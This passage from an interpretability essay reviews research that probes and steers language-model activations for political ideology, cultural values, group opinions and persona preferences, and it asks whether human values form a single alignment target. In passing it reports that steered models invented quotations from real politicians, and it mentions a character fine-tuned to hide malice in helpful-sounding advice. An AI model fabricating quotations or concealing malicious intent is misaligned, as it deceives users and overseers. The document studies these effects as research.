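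Nourji then ranked all the heads in a model by how well they predicted ideology. The rankings for Congress and the European Parliament correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, while each correlated with the ranking for the letter-reversal task at 0.48 to 0.62. So the same parts of the model carry ideology for both legislatures, which suggests that the model doesn't keep American and European politics in separate places.

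Two things weaken this conclusion. First, a head's 128 numbers could hold an American direction and a different European one, and comparing rankings wouldn't reveal the difference. Applying the American probes to the Europeans without retraining, as Kim and colleagues did with news outlets, would have been a more direct test. Second, the two political prompts were worded almost identically, while the letter-reversal prompt was quite different. Heads that gather facts about a named person when the model has to write a statement might rank highly for both groups of politicians, whatever the probe predicts. A control that kept the political prompt but predicted something else, such as the politicians' ages, would help test this.

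### More than one dimension

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its activations to look for information about the author's party. When asked directly, the model named the correct party 64.4% of the time. This figure is low partly because many of the tweets aren't about politics.

A trained probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning it scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time (guessing gives 50%). A simpler method, which uses the difference between the two parties' average activations as the direction, reached an AUC of only 0.715. Tam infers from the gap that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension.

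A trained probe can do much better than the simple direction even when party takes up a single dimension, so the gap alone doesn't show that party takes up several. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats, plus an amount that depends on the tweet's topic. The second is that amount by itself. If both parties tweet about the same topics, their averages differ only in the first number, so the simple direction uses only that number, which still includes the topic amount. A trained probe learns to subtract the second number from the first, which recovers party perfectly.

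Tam got better evidence by removing the trained direction from the activations. If the model represented party along only one dimension, its completions should have become neutral. The model did complete an opening about Bernie Sanders with a plain biographical description. But it continued "Medicare for All would" by describing a step back for patient care, and it kept a left-leaning framing in a sentence about repealing Obamacare. Tam offers extra dimensions as one explanation. The model may also rebuild the signal in later layers, or have a general lean that no single direction contains.

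Pushing the activations along the trained direction could change which side the model argued. When steered left on a $15 minimum wage, the model cited an Economic Policy Institute study showing benefits for about 41 million workers. When steered right, it cited a Cato Institute study showing a cost of $1,200 a year for the average family. The model also attributed invented quotations to real politicians. On repealing Obamacare, however, it argued against repeal when steered in either direction. Tam tested 150 prompts but illustrates the results with examples, so it is hard to say how often steering reversed the model's position.

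Steering along the direction found by Kim and colleagues also fails on some political tasks. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered three models along it while asking them to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as a liberal or conservative voter. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of the steering. Steering the conservative persona to the right made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden, made Llama-3.1 more likely to choose Trump, as expected, and barely affected Qwen-2.5.

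Steering did affect how the models judged the bias of 240 political statements. When steered left, Llama-2 labeled more of them conservative, as if it were judging from its new position, while Llama-3.1 mostly labeled more of them liberal. Zhang concludes that models represent political ideology in several partly separate structures. This is a problem for a version of the adjustable concept with a single political number, since changing that number should change votes as well as essays, but less so for a version with five numbers. Zhang also notes that post-training may have made the models harder to steer on elections.

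*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues) uses four political dimensions because a single axis can conflate different concepts. By contrast, *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) starts from the observation that fine-tuning a model on one political topic shifts its stance on others, which suggests that the topics share something.

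### Steering cultural values

Countries' values differ in ways that a left–right scale doesn't capture. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. They turned ten World Values Survey questions into 600 everyday dilemmas. For example, a question about how important religion is became a dilemma in which the model has to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones.

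To find a direction, Dang and colleagues ran each dilemma through the model twice, once followed by the secular option and once by the traditional one, and averaged the differences in activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

They found the direction for the other axis in the same way. None of the text used to find the directions mentioned a country. They then added a multiple of *v* to the activations of three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, to move the models toward the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the map. Combining this steering with a prompt that described the country brought the models closer to the real positions, on average, than either did alone.

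If a model kept a separate set of values for each country, directions that contain no information about countries should do little to move it towards a particular one. However, the researchers chose how strongly to steer towards each country by minimising the distance to its real position, so some of the match comes from the survey data. The result also doesn't show that a model uses these directions when a prompt names Vietnam. In Gemma, adding the country prompt moved the answers further along the path that steering alone had produced, as one would expect if the two used the same mechanism, but in Qwen it changed the path.

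Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other, by 72 to 81% as much on average. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.47, but the models' coupling still looks too strong. If countries vary about equally on both axes, a country one unit higher on the first will on average be only 0.47 units higher on the second. The two kinds of steering moved the models along nearly overlapping paths, so these small models may have something closer to one broad direction, from conservative to liberal, than to two.

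That would fit the earlier finding that value profiles work better when their wording discourages broad conclusions from a single answer. But the coupling varied with the setting. With steering alone, the unintended movement in Llama was 52% of the intended movement for legal dilemmas and 81% for workplace ones. A single scale that worked the same way everywhere would not produce that difference.

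### Features for particular groups

The activations may also contain information specific to each group. In the 2026 conference paper *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked for this information with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at once, and a single feature is often easier to interpret than a single number in the activations.

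Jahanparast and colleagues tested 22 demographic groups and found features in the attention heads that selectively encode particular ones. Changing these features moved the model's answers closer to a given group's or further from them. This result fits the separate-concepts account, but it also fits a shared function *f(x, g)*, which needs *g* as an input. A feature that is active only for Catholics may just indicate that the prompt is about Catholics, and changing it would then be like changing the word in the prompt. It would support the separate-concepts account only if it also encoded Catholics' verdicts on particular policies, independently of whatever produces other groups' verdicts.

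*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested whether race affects a model's credit decisions. Steering showed that information about race influenced the decisions, but a sparse autoencoder found no features specific to race. Either the model spreads the information over many features, or the autoencoder, with about 16,000 features, was too coarse to isolate it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that models have distributed representations of race and ethnicity. In some models these are tied more to geography or language, and in others to culture or history.

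On balance, the evidence favours shared dimensions. The left–right probes carried over from politicians to news outlets, the same attention heads ranked highly for two legislatures, and directions learned without reference to any country moved models towards the values of four countries. The main evidence against shared dimensions is the group-selective features, but either account would predict such features at the point where the model reads the group's label.

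### A map of 169 groups

The compact form implies that groups with similar opinions should have similar activations. Robbani tested this on Mistral-7B with 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Like da Silva and colleagues, Robbani calculated the rank correlation between two sets of distances, in this case between groups of the same type. One set came from the groups' real answers in 15 Pew polls, and the other from the angle-based (cosine) distance between the activations that the groups' descriptions produced. A higher correlation means that the activations more closely reflect how similar the groups' real answers are.

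The match was often good, reaching about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party and for those defined by education and income. These figures allow for the luck involved in picking the best of 1,024 heads. When Robbani shuffled the groups, the best head typically scored 0.2 to 0.3. A single head in layer 11 had a statistically significant match with the real map for all six types of group.

The descriptions of similar groups also contain similar words, which could produce a map like this without any knowledge of opinions. Robbani used another model to measure how similar the words were and removed the effect of that similarity. The head in layer 11 still scored 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six types. The drop was largest for education and income, from 0.67 to 0.35, probably because phrases for neighbouring income brackets resemble each other. The result for race and religion was no longer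 clearly different from chance. A second model, Qwen3-8B, had a similar map in a different head, and that map was also weakest for race and religion.

However, Mistral-7B hardly uses this map when it answers. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the model's predicted answers came only about 0.004 closer to those of the newly named group. The total error was about 0.37, so the swap removed less than 2% of it. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but swapping the identity changed the model's answer by only 1.7 points.

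In a later measurement on another set of questions, the effect of a swap was 3.2% of the error, or 3.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the model. The table shows these results alongside the quality of the map.

| Groups defined by | Match between internal and real map | Effect of swap, base model | Effect of swap, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
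| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Swapping the group label has the most effect for groups defined by race and ideology, even though the model's internal representations of them are among its worst. It has almost no effect for groups defined by education and income, whose representations are among the best.

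Robbani also used activation patching, which replaces the model's activations at the words naming one group with those from a question about a different group. For race and ideology, patching all 32 heads of layer 11 moved the answers towards the second group's real answers by 42% as much as changing the prompt did. This was the only result that survived every statistical correction. Patching only the head with the good map never produced a significant shift in that direction. For race and religion, it moved the answers away from the second group's real answers in all 12 pairs of groups tested.

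Part of the explanation may be that the map, which Robbani drew from descriptions of the groups alone, is weaker when the prompt includes a survey question. Adding one lowered the match from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party and from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income. The quality of this weaker map didn't predict which labels affected the answers either. Mistral-7B might also store the same information in several layers, in which case patching one of them would have little effect.

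### What the probes know about groups

Jahanparast and colleagues report that probes on a model's activations come 52 to 66% closer to groups' real answers than the model's outputs do, about as close as fine-tuning gets, with a small fraction of the computation. They trace the gap to the unembeddings, which don't correctly convert the information still in the residual stream after the last layer into percentages. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) studied seven models and six national elections and likewise found that probes sometimes predict voters' choices better than the outputs do.

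Robbani's probes also came closer to the real answers than the model's own answers did, by 21 to 31% for the single head in layer 11. The more relevant comparison for groups is with a group-blind baseline, which Robbani made from the other groups' real answers. This baseline came closer than every probe for every type of group. For groups defined by age and party, the average distance from the real answers was 0.300 for the model's own answers, 0.211 for a probe and 0.133 for the baseline.

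A probe can be much more accurate than a model's outputs without containing any information about groups. Suppose 68% of one group and 72% of another support a policy, and the model's estimate is 95% for both, an average error of 25 points. A probe that has learned that about 70% of Americans support such policies, and predicts 70% for both groups, has an average error of 2 points, which is 92% smaller.

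Robbani checked for this by having the probes rank groups by their answers to each question. The correlation with the real ranking was between 0.02 and 0.07 for probes that read all of layer 11. The model's own answers scored slightly higher, at 0.06 to 0.11, and a perfect method would have scored above 0.8, given the size of the survey samples. The internal map can still be good because it reflects differences averaged over hundreds of questions. A model may represent Democrats in their twenties as similar to Democrats in their thirties without being able to predict which group more strongly supports a particular gun law.

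The two studies mostly agree, since both find more accurate information about survey answers inside the model than in its outputs. Robbani points out that Jahanparast and colleagues scored the predictions for each group against that group's own answers. Such a score can rise just because the predictions better match what Americans think in general. Correcting the model's overconfidence can't explain the whole gain, because the error hardly changed when Robbani rescaled the model's answers to make them less extreme.

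The two studies seem to disagree more about whether the model uses information about groups, since Jahanparast and colleagues could steer answers towards particular groups and Robbani mostly couldn't. But they intervened differently. Robbani copied raw activations at a single layer, and exaggerating the change fivefold made the answers worse. Jahanparast and colleagues changed a few chosen features, which may disturb the rest of the activations less. Robbani's groups were also narrower, with a median of 132 survey respondents each. And steering shows only that a model's answers can respond when someone deliberately changes a feature. An ordinary change of label could still have little effect.

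Robbani's results fit none of the three accounts well. The map supports the adjustable-concept account, but that account needs the shared scale to shape the answers, and the scale barely influences them. The failure to rank groups on individual questions is an equally serious problem for the idea that the model stores each group's verdicts, or reports of them, because either store should contain that information.

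The most likely reason is that Mistral-7B is a weak model that contains little information about how these groups differ. Kim and colleagues, Tam, Nourji, Zhang, Robbani, and Dang and colleagues all examined the internals of models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Group labels change the answers of much stronger models far more. GPT-6.1-Sol, for instance, exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans, so its stored information about the parties does affect its answers. Robbani's finding that a model can represent groups well internally without using that information may therefore not apply to it. The finding of shared directions is more likely than Robbani's to hold for larger models, since it has appeared in several model families, but these experiments have not shown that it does.

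## Whether different perspectives share one way of evaluating

The left–right directions and group-selective features inside models mostly show that a model represents who is speaking, but not how it uses that information. A model that represents the speaker as a Republican could evaluate a health-insurance policy with the same mechanisms it uses for everyone, or with mechanisms it uses only for Republicans.

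Two perspectives can share a way of evaluating and still disagree about which things are good. A model might have one internal state that means "this is good" for every speaker, while the speaker determines which things produce it. To look for such a state, researchers find a direction in the activations that tracks what one speaker favours, then change the speaker and check whether the same direction also tracks what the new speaker favours.

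### From choices to a preference direction

Gilg and colleagues did this with two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They started with the Assistant, each model's default character. They gave the model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and it chose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five collections, including real ChatGPT conversations, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

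They converted the choices into a score for each task, its utility, using what statisticians call a Thurstonian model. It assumes that the appeal of task *i* varies from one occasion to the next around an average *μ<sub>i</sub>*, with standard deviation *σ<sub>i</sub>*, and that the more appealing task wins. The probability of choosing *i* over *j* is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

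where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1 and task *i* has a utility 1 higher than task *j*, the model should choose *i* about 76% of the time. The utilities are the values of *μ* that make the recorded choices most probable.

Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities of 4,000 tasks from the model's activations at the token that closes the user's message. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they tested the probe on a topic entirely excluded from training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

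A probe could do this well by detecting the topic rather than an evaluation, if it had learned that the Assistant likes coding and dislikes fraud. To rule this out, Gilg and colleagues changed the preference and kept the task the same. In one test, they put a ten-sentence biography before each task and edited a single sentence, for example from being fascinated by TED talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. The task that matched the edited sentence came first among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. The direction therefore fits their definition of an evaluative representation, which is one that tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context.

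In Gemma, the direction also affected choices. When the researchers added it to the activations at one task's words and subtracted it from those at the other's, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

### The Assistant's direction in other characters

Gilg and colleagues next had Gemma play six other characters: a mathematician, a strategist who craves power, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They measured new utilities for each character and applied the Assistant's probe without retraining it.

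Kross's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that had learned the Assistant's preferences perfectly, and nothing else, would score −0.146 on Kross. The probe trained on the Assistant scored +0.243. The researchers trained a probe on each of the seven characters, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe scored higher than the correlation between the two characters' utilities.

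The results on harmful tasks are also consistent with Kross and the Assistant sharing the direction. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and read the probe after a reply that complied with each request. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average when Gemma was the Assistant, but 1.15 higher when it was Kross. A probe trained on a separate text encoder, which represents the content of the conversation, still scored harmful tasks lower when Gemma was Kross. In Qwen, playing Kross reduced the difference but didn't reverse it.

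Still, the probe transfers only partially. Its predictions correlate at 0.243 with Kross's preferences, so they account for about 6% of the variance. When the researchers trained a probe on one of the six characters and tested it while Gemma played another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the character Gemma was playing, but at 0.67 with those of the character it was trained on.

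A likely explanation is that each probe learns a mixture. One part is a general signal of favour, which follows the speaker. The rest consists of shortcuts such as "maths is good", which stay the same when the speaker changes. Training on several characters should weaken the shortcuts, because a mathematician and a slacker disagree about maths. Gilg and colleagues found that going from one training character to four, with the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, raised the average correlation on an unseen character from 0.49 to 0.71. (Four characters are also more likely to include one that resembles the unseen character, which may explain part of the rise.)

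Steering transferred more fully. Steering the model along the Assistant's direction changed how often each character chose a given task by 81 to 96 percentage points. It could make the character Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so the direction doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences common to all the characters and concluded that there is no clear sign of any. If a single hidden agent were playing every persona, as some people think, a probe's errors should lean towards that agent's preferences, and the Assistant seems the obvious candidate. But after allowing for the preferences of the training character and the tested character, the predictions most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The Assistant came second, about level with Aura and the strategist. The characters could still use the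 same machinery to like different things.

### Where the sharing weakens

Different perspectives may share a way of evaluating that involves several directions in a model's activations. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99% of its choices stayed the same, so other directions must carry enough information for the model to choose. A second direction predicted the preferences of various personas almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. A third worked about as well on personas with positive tastes (around 0.50) but poorly on those whose prompts reversed the model's usual preferences (around 0.16). The third direction seems to be shared only among perspectives that have much in common.

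The results from the larger model, Qwen, are less favourable. Steering it along its own preference direction changed its choices by at most 6 percentage points, at a strength that gave almost full control over Gemma's. Steering up to 40 times as strong changed them by 5 to 17 points, although this pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, so that the character was in its weights as well as in the prompt. Each probe worked well on its own character, with a correlation of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. But the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe at 0.05 with the Assistant's.

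Training a character into the weights doesn't always have this effect. In a small Llama model, the Assistant's probe beat the similarity comparison for all eleven fine-tuned characters, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress different characters' preferences into a shared space while larger ones keep them apart. Their two models also differ in design, so the comparison can't separate size from other causes. But if size is the reason, the evidence for sharing may not apply to the strongest current models.

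### Characters are not surveyed groups

Nobody has polled slackers on which tasks they would rather complete, so there are no human answers to compare with the model's answers as a slacker. The prompts also spell out many of the preferences that the model would have to infer from a group label. For instance, the mathematician's prompt includes the view that creative writing feels like a waste of time. If a prompt contains only the label "Catholic", the model has to supply Catholics' views on immigration itself.

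In an appendix, Gilg and colleagues tried two political personas, a progressive Democrat and a conservative Republican. They rewrote OpinionQA questions as first-person statements and read the Assistant's probe after the model had apparently made each statement. In Qwen, the difference between the scores of liberal and conservative statements changed sign when the party in the prompt changed. In Gemma, the difference was large for the Democrat and almost zero for the Republican. On harm, by contrast, only Gemma's scores clearly reversed.

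This is weaker evidence than the result for Kross. The prompts still list beliefs, such as limited government for the Republican, and language models decided which party each statement belonged to. The survey supplied the questions, but the test didn't use Democrats' and Republicans' answers. With no party in the prompt, the text encoder separated liberal from conservative statements about as well as the models' own activations did.

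### What counts as good for liberals and conservatives

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used a shorter prompt that told a model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican, without listing any beliefs. They tested eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters to see how each persona changed the associations between concepts.

The researchers recorded a model's activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and collective–individual. Each axis was the average difference in activations between the words in ten pairs of opposites. They did this separately for each persona, so the liberal and conservative personas each had their own good–bad axis. The cosine between two axes measures how closely the model associates the concepts. It is 1 if the axes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and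 −1 if they are opposed.

With no persona, a word's position on Llama 3.1 8B's liberal–conservative axis had almost no correlation with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). With a liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end tended to be nearer the good end (a correlation of 0.75), and with a conservative persona, the same was true of words nearer the conservative end (0.79).

Party loyalty alone can explain that result, without any views on policy. But alignment with "good" also changed for concepts that name no party. "Collective" aligned with "good" at 0.29 for the liberal and was nearly unrelated to it for the conservative. "Hard" aligned with "good" at 0.29 for the conservative and was unrelated to it for the liberal. These changes count somewhat against the reports account, because storing only sentences like "Republicans oppose this bill" would not explain why "hard" moves closer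 to "good" when the model speaks as a Republican.

The researchers subtracted the conservative's alignments from the liberal's for all 528 pairs of axes and compared the results across models. The differences correlated at 0.84 on average, so the eight models changed in much the same way between the two perspectives. The researchers then trained one word2vec model on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and another on conservative ones. Word2vec is an older kind of model that learns the positions of words from their neighbours. The differences between these two models correlated with the language models' differences at 0.64 on average.

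A one-sentence prompt produces associations fairly similar to those of a model trained only on one side's text. This is consistent with the separate-concepts account, but a single adjustable system that had learned both sides' associations well would produce the same pattern.

The model also uses a persona's changed associations when it rates words. Kozlowski and colleagues steered Llama along one axis, such as soft–hard, while it rated words on another, such as good–bad. They then tested how well each persona's alignments between axes predicted the changes in ratings. For the conservative persona, the changes had a correlation of 0.74 with its own alignments and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. For the liberal persona, the correlations were 0.59 with its own alignments and 0.44 with the conservative persona's.

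Their most useful experiment for comparing the accounts held the evaluative direction fixed. They trained probes to separate acceptable from unacceptable acts, using uncontroversial cases and no persona in the prompt. For example, telling a supervisor you are sick is acceptable if you are, but not if you want to avoid a shift. The probes were about 99% accurate on new acts of this kind and remained highly accurate when the model spoke as a liberal or a conservative.

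The same probes gave opposite results for liberals and conservatives on contested acts, which involved subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. For 150 acts that conservatives would be expected to defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% when Llama spoke as a liberal and 67–97% when it spoke as a conservative, depending on the type of probe. GPT-5-mini chose which side would defend each act, so this test doesn't use survey answers either. The equation *f(x, g) = m(x) + d(x, g)* describes this pattern, with *d* small for uncontested acts and large for contested ones.

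### Different inputs or a different concept

There are two ways to read these results. On one, the model has a single evaluation and the persona changes what goes into it. A conservative persona makes the model represent owning a gun as self-reliance, say, and the usual evaluation then approves of it. On the other, the acts look the same to every persona, but "good" itself means something different to each. If *h* is the representation of an act *x* and *w* is the direction that stands for "good", the readings are

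$$f(x, g) = w \cdot h(x, g) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x, g) = w_g \cdot h(x)$$

A change in the cosine between two axes doesn't show which axis moved. Suppose a model represents each axis with two numbers and, without a persona, "good" is (1, 0) and "liberal" is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If a liberal persona moves "liberal" to (0.4, 0.92), the cosine rises to 0.4. It also rises to 0.4 if "liberal" stays at (0, 1) and "good" moves to (0.92, 0.4).

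The fixed probes are more informative. They gave contested acts very different scores under the two personas. If only the meaning of "good" had changed, each act would have kept the same score, so the representations of the acts must have changed. This favours the first reading as at least a large part of the explanation.

The model's direction for "good" could tilt quite a bit before a fixed probe confused lying to a supervisor with telling the truth, because the two are probably far apart in the activations. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the direction stayed the same. Gilg and colleagues found that the probes for their seven characters pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.09. They don't take this as evidence of separate representations, since different weights can pick up the same signal when the numbers in the activations are correlated.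 A persona could also mainly change how the model represents an act while slightly changing what it counts as good.

There is a sense in which the first reading is bound to be true, because a prompt never changes a model's weights. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, make use of this to predict elections. Part of each layer, called the multi-layer perceptron, computes

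$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

where the directions *v<sub>i</sub>* are fixed weights and only the amounts *m<sub>i</sub>* depend on the input. Ball and colleagues found directions that make the model more likely to name a particular party, then recorded how strongly descriptions of different voters activated them. Every voter's description uses the same directions by different amounts.

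However, a model with a separate store for each group would also fit this formula. The store for Catholics could be a set of fixed directions that are active only when the speaker is Catholic. So fixed directions support the adjustable-concept account only if the model uses the same ones for different groups' evaluations of the same policies.

A version of the separate-concepts account could be true even if a model reuses one evaluative direction. The model could use unrelated calculations to work out what Democrats and Republicans think, then represent both results along the same direction, which later layers use to choose an answer. Probes would transfer between the parties, and steering along that direction would affect both. Gilg and colleagues' results are good evidence that Gemma represents different characters' evaluations along a shared direction, but much weaker evidence that it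 uses the same calculation to produce them.

One candidate for a shared calculation comes from moral foundations theory, a theory in psychology that divides morality into a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these foundations correspond to highly separable directions inside models. If *m<sub>k</sub>(x)* is how strongly an act bears on foundation *k*, a group's verdict could be

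$$f(x, g) = \sum_k u_{gk}\, m_k(x)$$

with liberals giving more weight to some foundations and conservatives to others. This is the compact form of the adjustable concept, except that its numbers have names. Separable directions make such a calculation possible. To show that a model performs it, researchers would have to find that naming a group changes the weights *u<sub>gk</sub>* and leaves the foundations themselves alone.

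### When the direction follows the role

These probes may also be measuring something less than approval. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. On new questions, the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

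If an ethics probe reverses when a model plays opposite day, that doesn't prove the model has begun to evaluate from another perspective, because playing the game doesn't give anyone a new moral outlook. The probe may track which answer suits the conversation, which is usually also the ethical one.

Lampinen and colleagues tried to remove this effect from the factuality probe by including opposite-day examples in its training. During a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the new probe still reversed on questions related to that subject, but its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores reversed each time the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model changed them much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude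 that the model was playing roles and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

The political personas show a similar pattern. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained truth probes on uncontroversial facts. Under the conservative persona, the median probability of "true" for contested liberal claims fell well below 50%, while most ordinary facts kept their classification. Judgements of truth and morality therefore both shifted with the persona's political side. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) report in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that various kinds of judgement in models run along one dominant axis, which encodes both what is good and what the model accepts as true. Gilg and colleagues trained their preference probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones. In Gemma, this separation also reversed when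 the model played a compulsive liar.

Together, these results suggest that the shared direction roughly represents what a character would favour, whether that means preferring a task, asserting a claim or approving of an act. Different perspectives can share such a direction more easily than a concept of value, since any character who speaks has to favour some answers over others.

The meaning of a direction can reverse with context. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model answer "yes" more often when they steered along it at the start of a conversation. The same steering made the model answer "no" more often after a conversation in which it had claimed spiritual powers, but still made it answer "yes" more often after the conversation about consciousness. Gilg and colleagues saw no reversal when they steered Gemma's characters, but an experimenter can't assume that a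 direction found with one group will mean the same thing with every other group.

### An experiment with surveyed groups

A decisive experiment would combine Gilg and colleagues' method with real survey answers. It would need a model that responds to group labels, because a probe can't show how a model evaluates on behalf of different groups if its evaluations barely differ. Robbani had the survey answers, but Mistral-7B's predictions for a group were hardly closer to that group's real answers than to another group's. For two of the three types of group tested, the result was about at chance.

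With a suitable model, the researchers could take the 22 groups for which Jahanparast and colleagues have trained probes and pick pairs that disagree about many policies. Some pairs should differ in age or religion, so that the results don't depend on party alone. The model would choose between policies on behalf of each group, and the researchers would turn the choices into utilities and check them against the survey. In half of the questions, the model would pick the policy that the group would rather reject, so that the researchers can distinguish the group's approval from the answer the model is about to give.

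Researchers would then train a probe on the model's choices when it speaks as a Democrat, for example, and apply it when the model speaks as a Republican. Suppose the two parties' utilities correlate at −0.3 on contested policies. If the probe has learned only what Democrats favour, its outputs should correlate with Republican utilities at about −0.3, or closer to zero if it has learned this imperfectly. A clearly positive correlation would mean that the probe detects something the model uses when speaking for either party. As a control, the Assistant would also describe what Republicans think without speaking as one. If the probe's direction responded just as strongly to these descriptions, it would probably encode facts about who approves of what, consistent with the reports account.

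That still wouldn't distinguish one calculation from several whose verdicts share a common form, but disabling parts of the model could. The researchers would look for parts whose removal scrambles the model's ranking of policies for Republicans but leaves it able to explain what each policy does. The same removal should also scramble the ranking for Democrats if the model uses one calculation for both parties, but leave it intact if the model uses separate ones. In either case, removing parts that only recognise the word "Republican" would hurt the Republican answers, but those answers should revert to the default perspective rather than become random. The researchers would have to remove many parts at once, since removing a single direction hardly affected Gemma's choices.

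Finally, the policies should include some that nobody has discussed, so that the model's training text contains no reports about them. The researchers could invent 200 proposals, describe what each would do, and poll about 1,000 members of each group, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points on any one answer. If the model predicted the groups' disagreements, and disabling the same parts ruined its predictions for every group, that would be very strong evidence for the adjustable-concept account. If the probe transferred but each group's predictions depended on different parts, the model would have separate evaluations that share only a way of expressing their results.

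## What this implies for the claim that human values are one concept

*Convergence of abstractions* describes pointing a fairly simple optimiser at a model's learned representation of human values as far from a sufficient alignment plan, but possibly a key stage of one. The ability of models to speak for many groups suggests an objection:

1. Language models reproduce group perspectives that conflict with one another.
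2. They therefore represent several value concepts, one for each perspective.
3. So no single concept they have learned deserves the name "human values".
4. So a developer who wants to align a model to "the" learned concept of human values has no definite target.

The premise is true in the sense that the objection requires. Current models show a sharper divide between Democrats and Republicans than real surveys do. This exaggeration doesn't weaken the premise, because exaggerated accounts of two groups' values can conflict as much as accurate ones. But if a developer chose one of the exaggerated accounts as a target, it would misrepresent the people it was supposed to serve.

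### Conflicting answers from one concept

A person needs only one concept of legality, applied to each country, to know that cannabis is legal in Canada and illegal in Singapore. On the adjustable-concept account, a model evaluates policies in a similar way, applying one concept to each group. A single concept should then produce conflicting answers for different groups, so the conflict doesn't show that the model has several concepts.

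The model might still have several value concepts. The best evidence against this is that Gemma represents the preferences of its default Assistant and of an evil character partly along one direction, but it could still calculate each set of preferences separately before representing them that way. The cannabis example also fits the account that models store only reports of what groups value, since a person can know what each country permits without judging whether it should. If that account is right, models don't have a value concept for any group.

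Even if human values are one adjustable concept, the alignment plan still lacks a target. Nobody can follow the instruction "do whatever is legal" without knowing which country's laws apply, and *f(x, g)* can't be evaluated until someone specifies *g*. A developer who finds one adjustable concept in a model must still choose *g*, just as they would have to choose among sixty separate concepts. The objection to the plan therefore doesn't depend on the claim that human values are several concepts.

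How much this matters depends on the question. The table shows invented ratings by two groups, from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | 10 | 8 |
| Medium taxes | 9 | 9 |
| High taxes | 8 | 10 |
| Famine | 0 | 0 |
| Abortion banned | 9 | 2 |
| Abortion legal | 2 | 9 |

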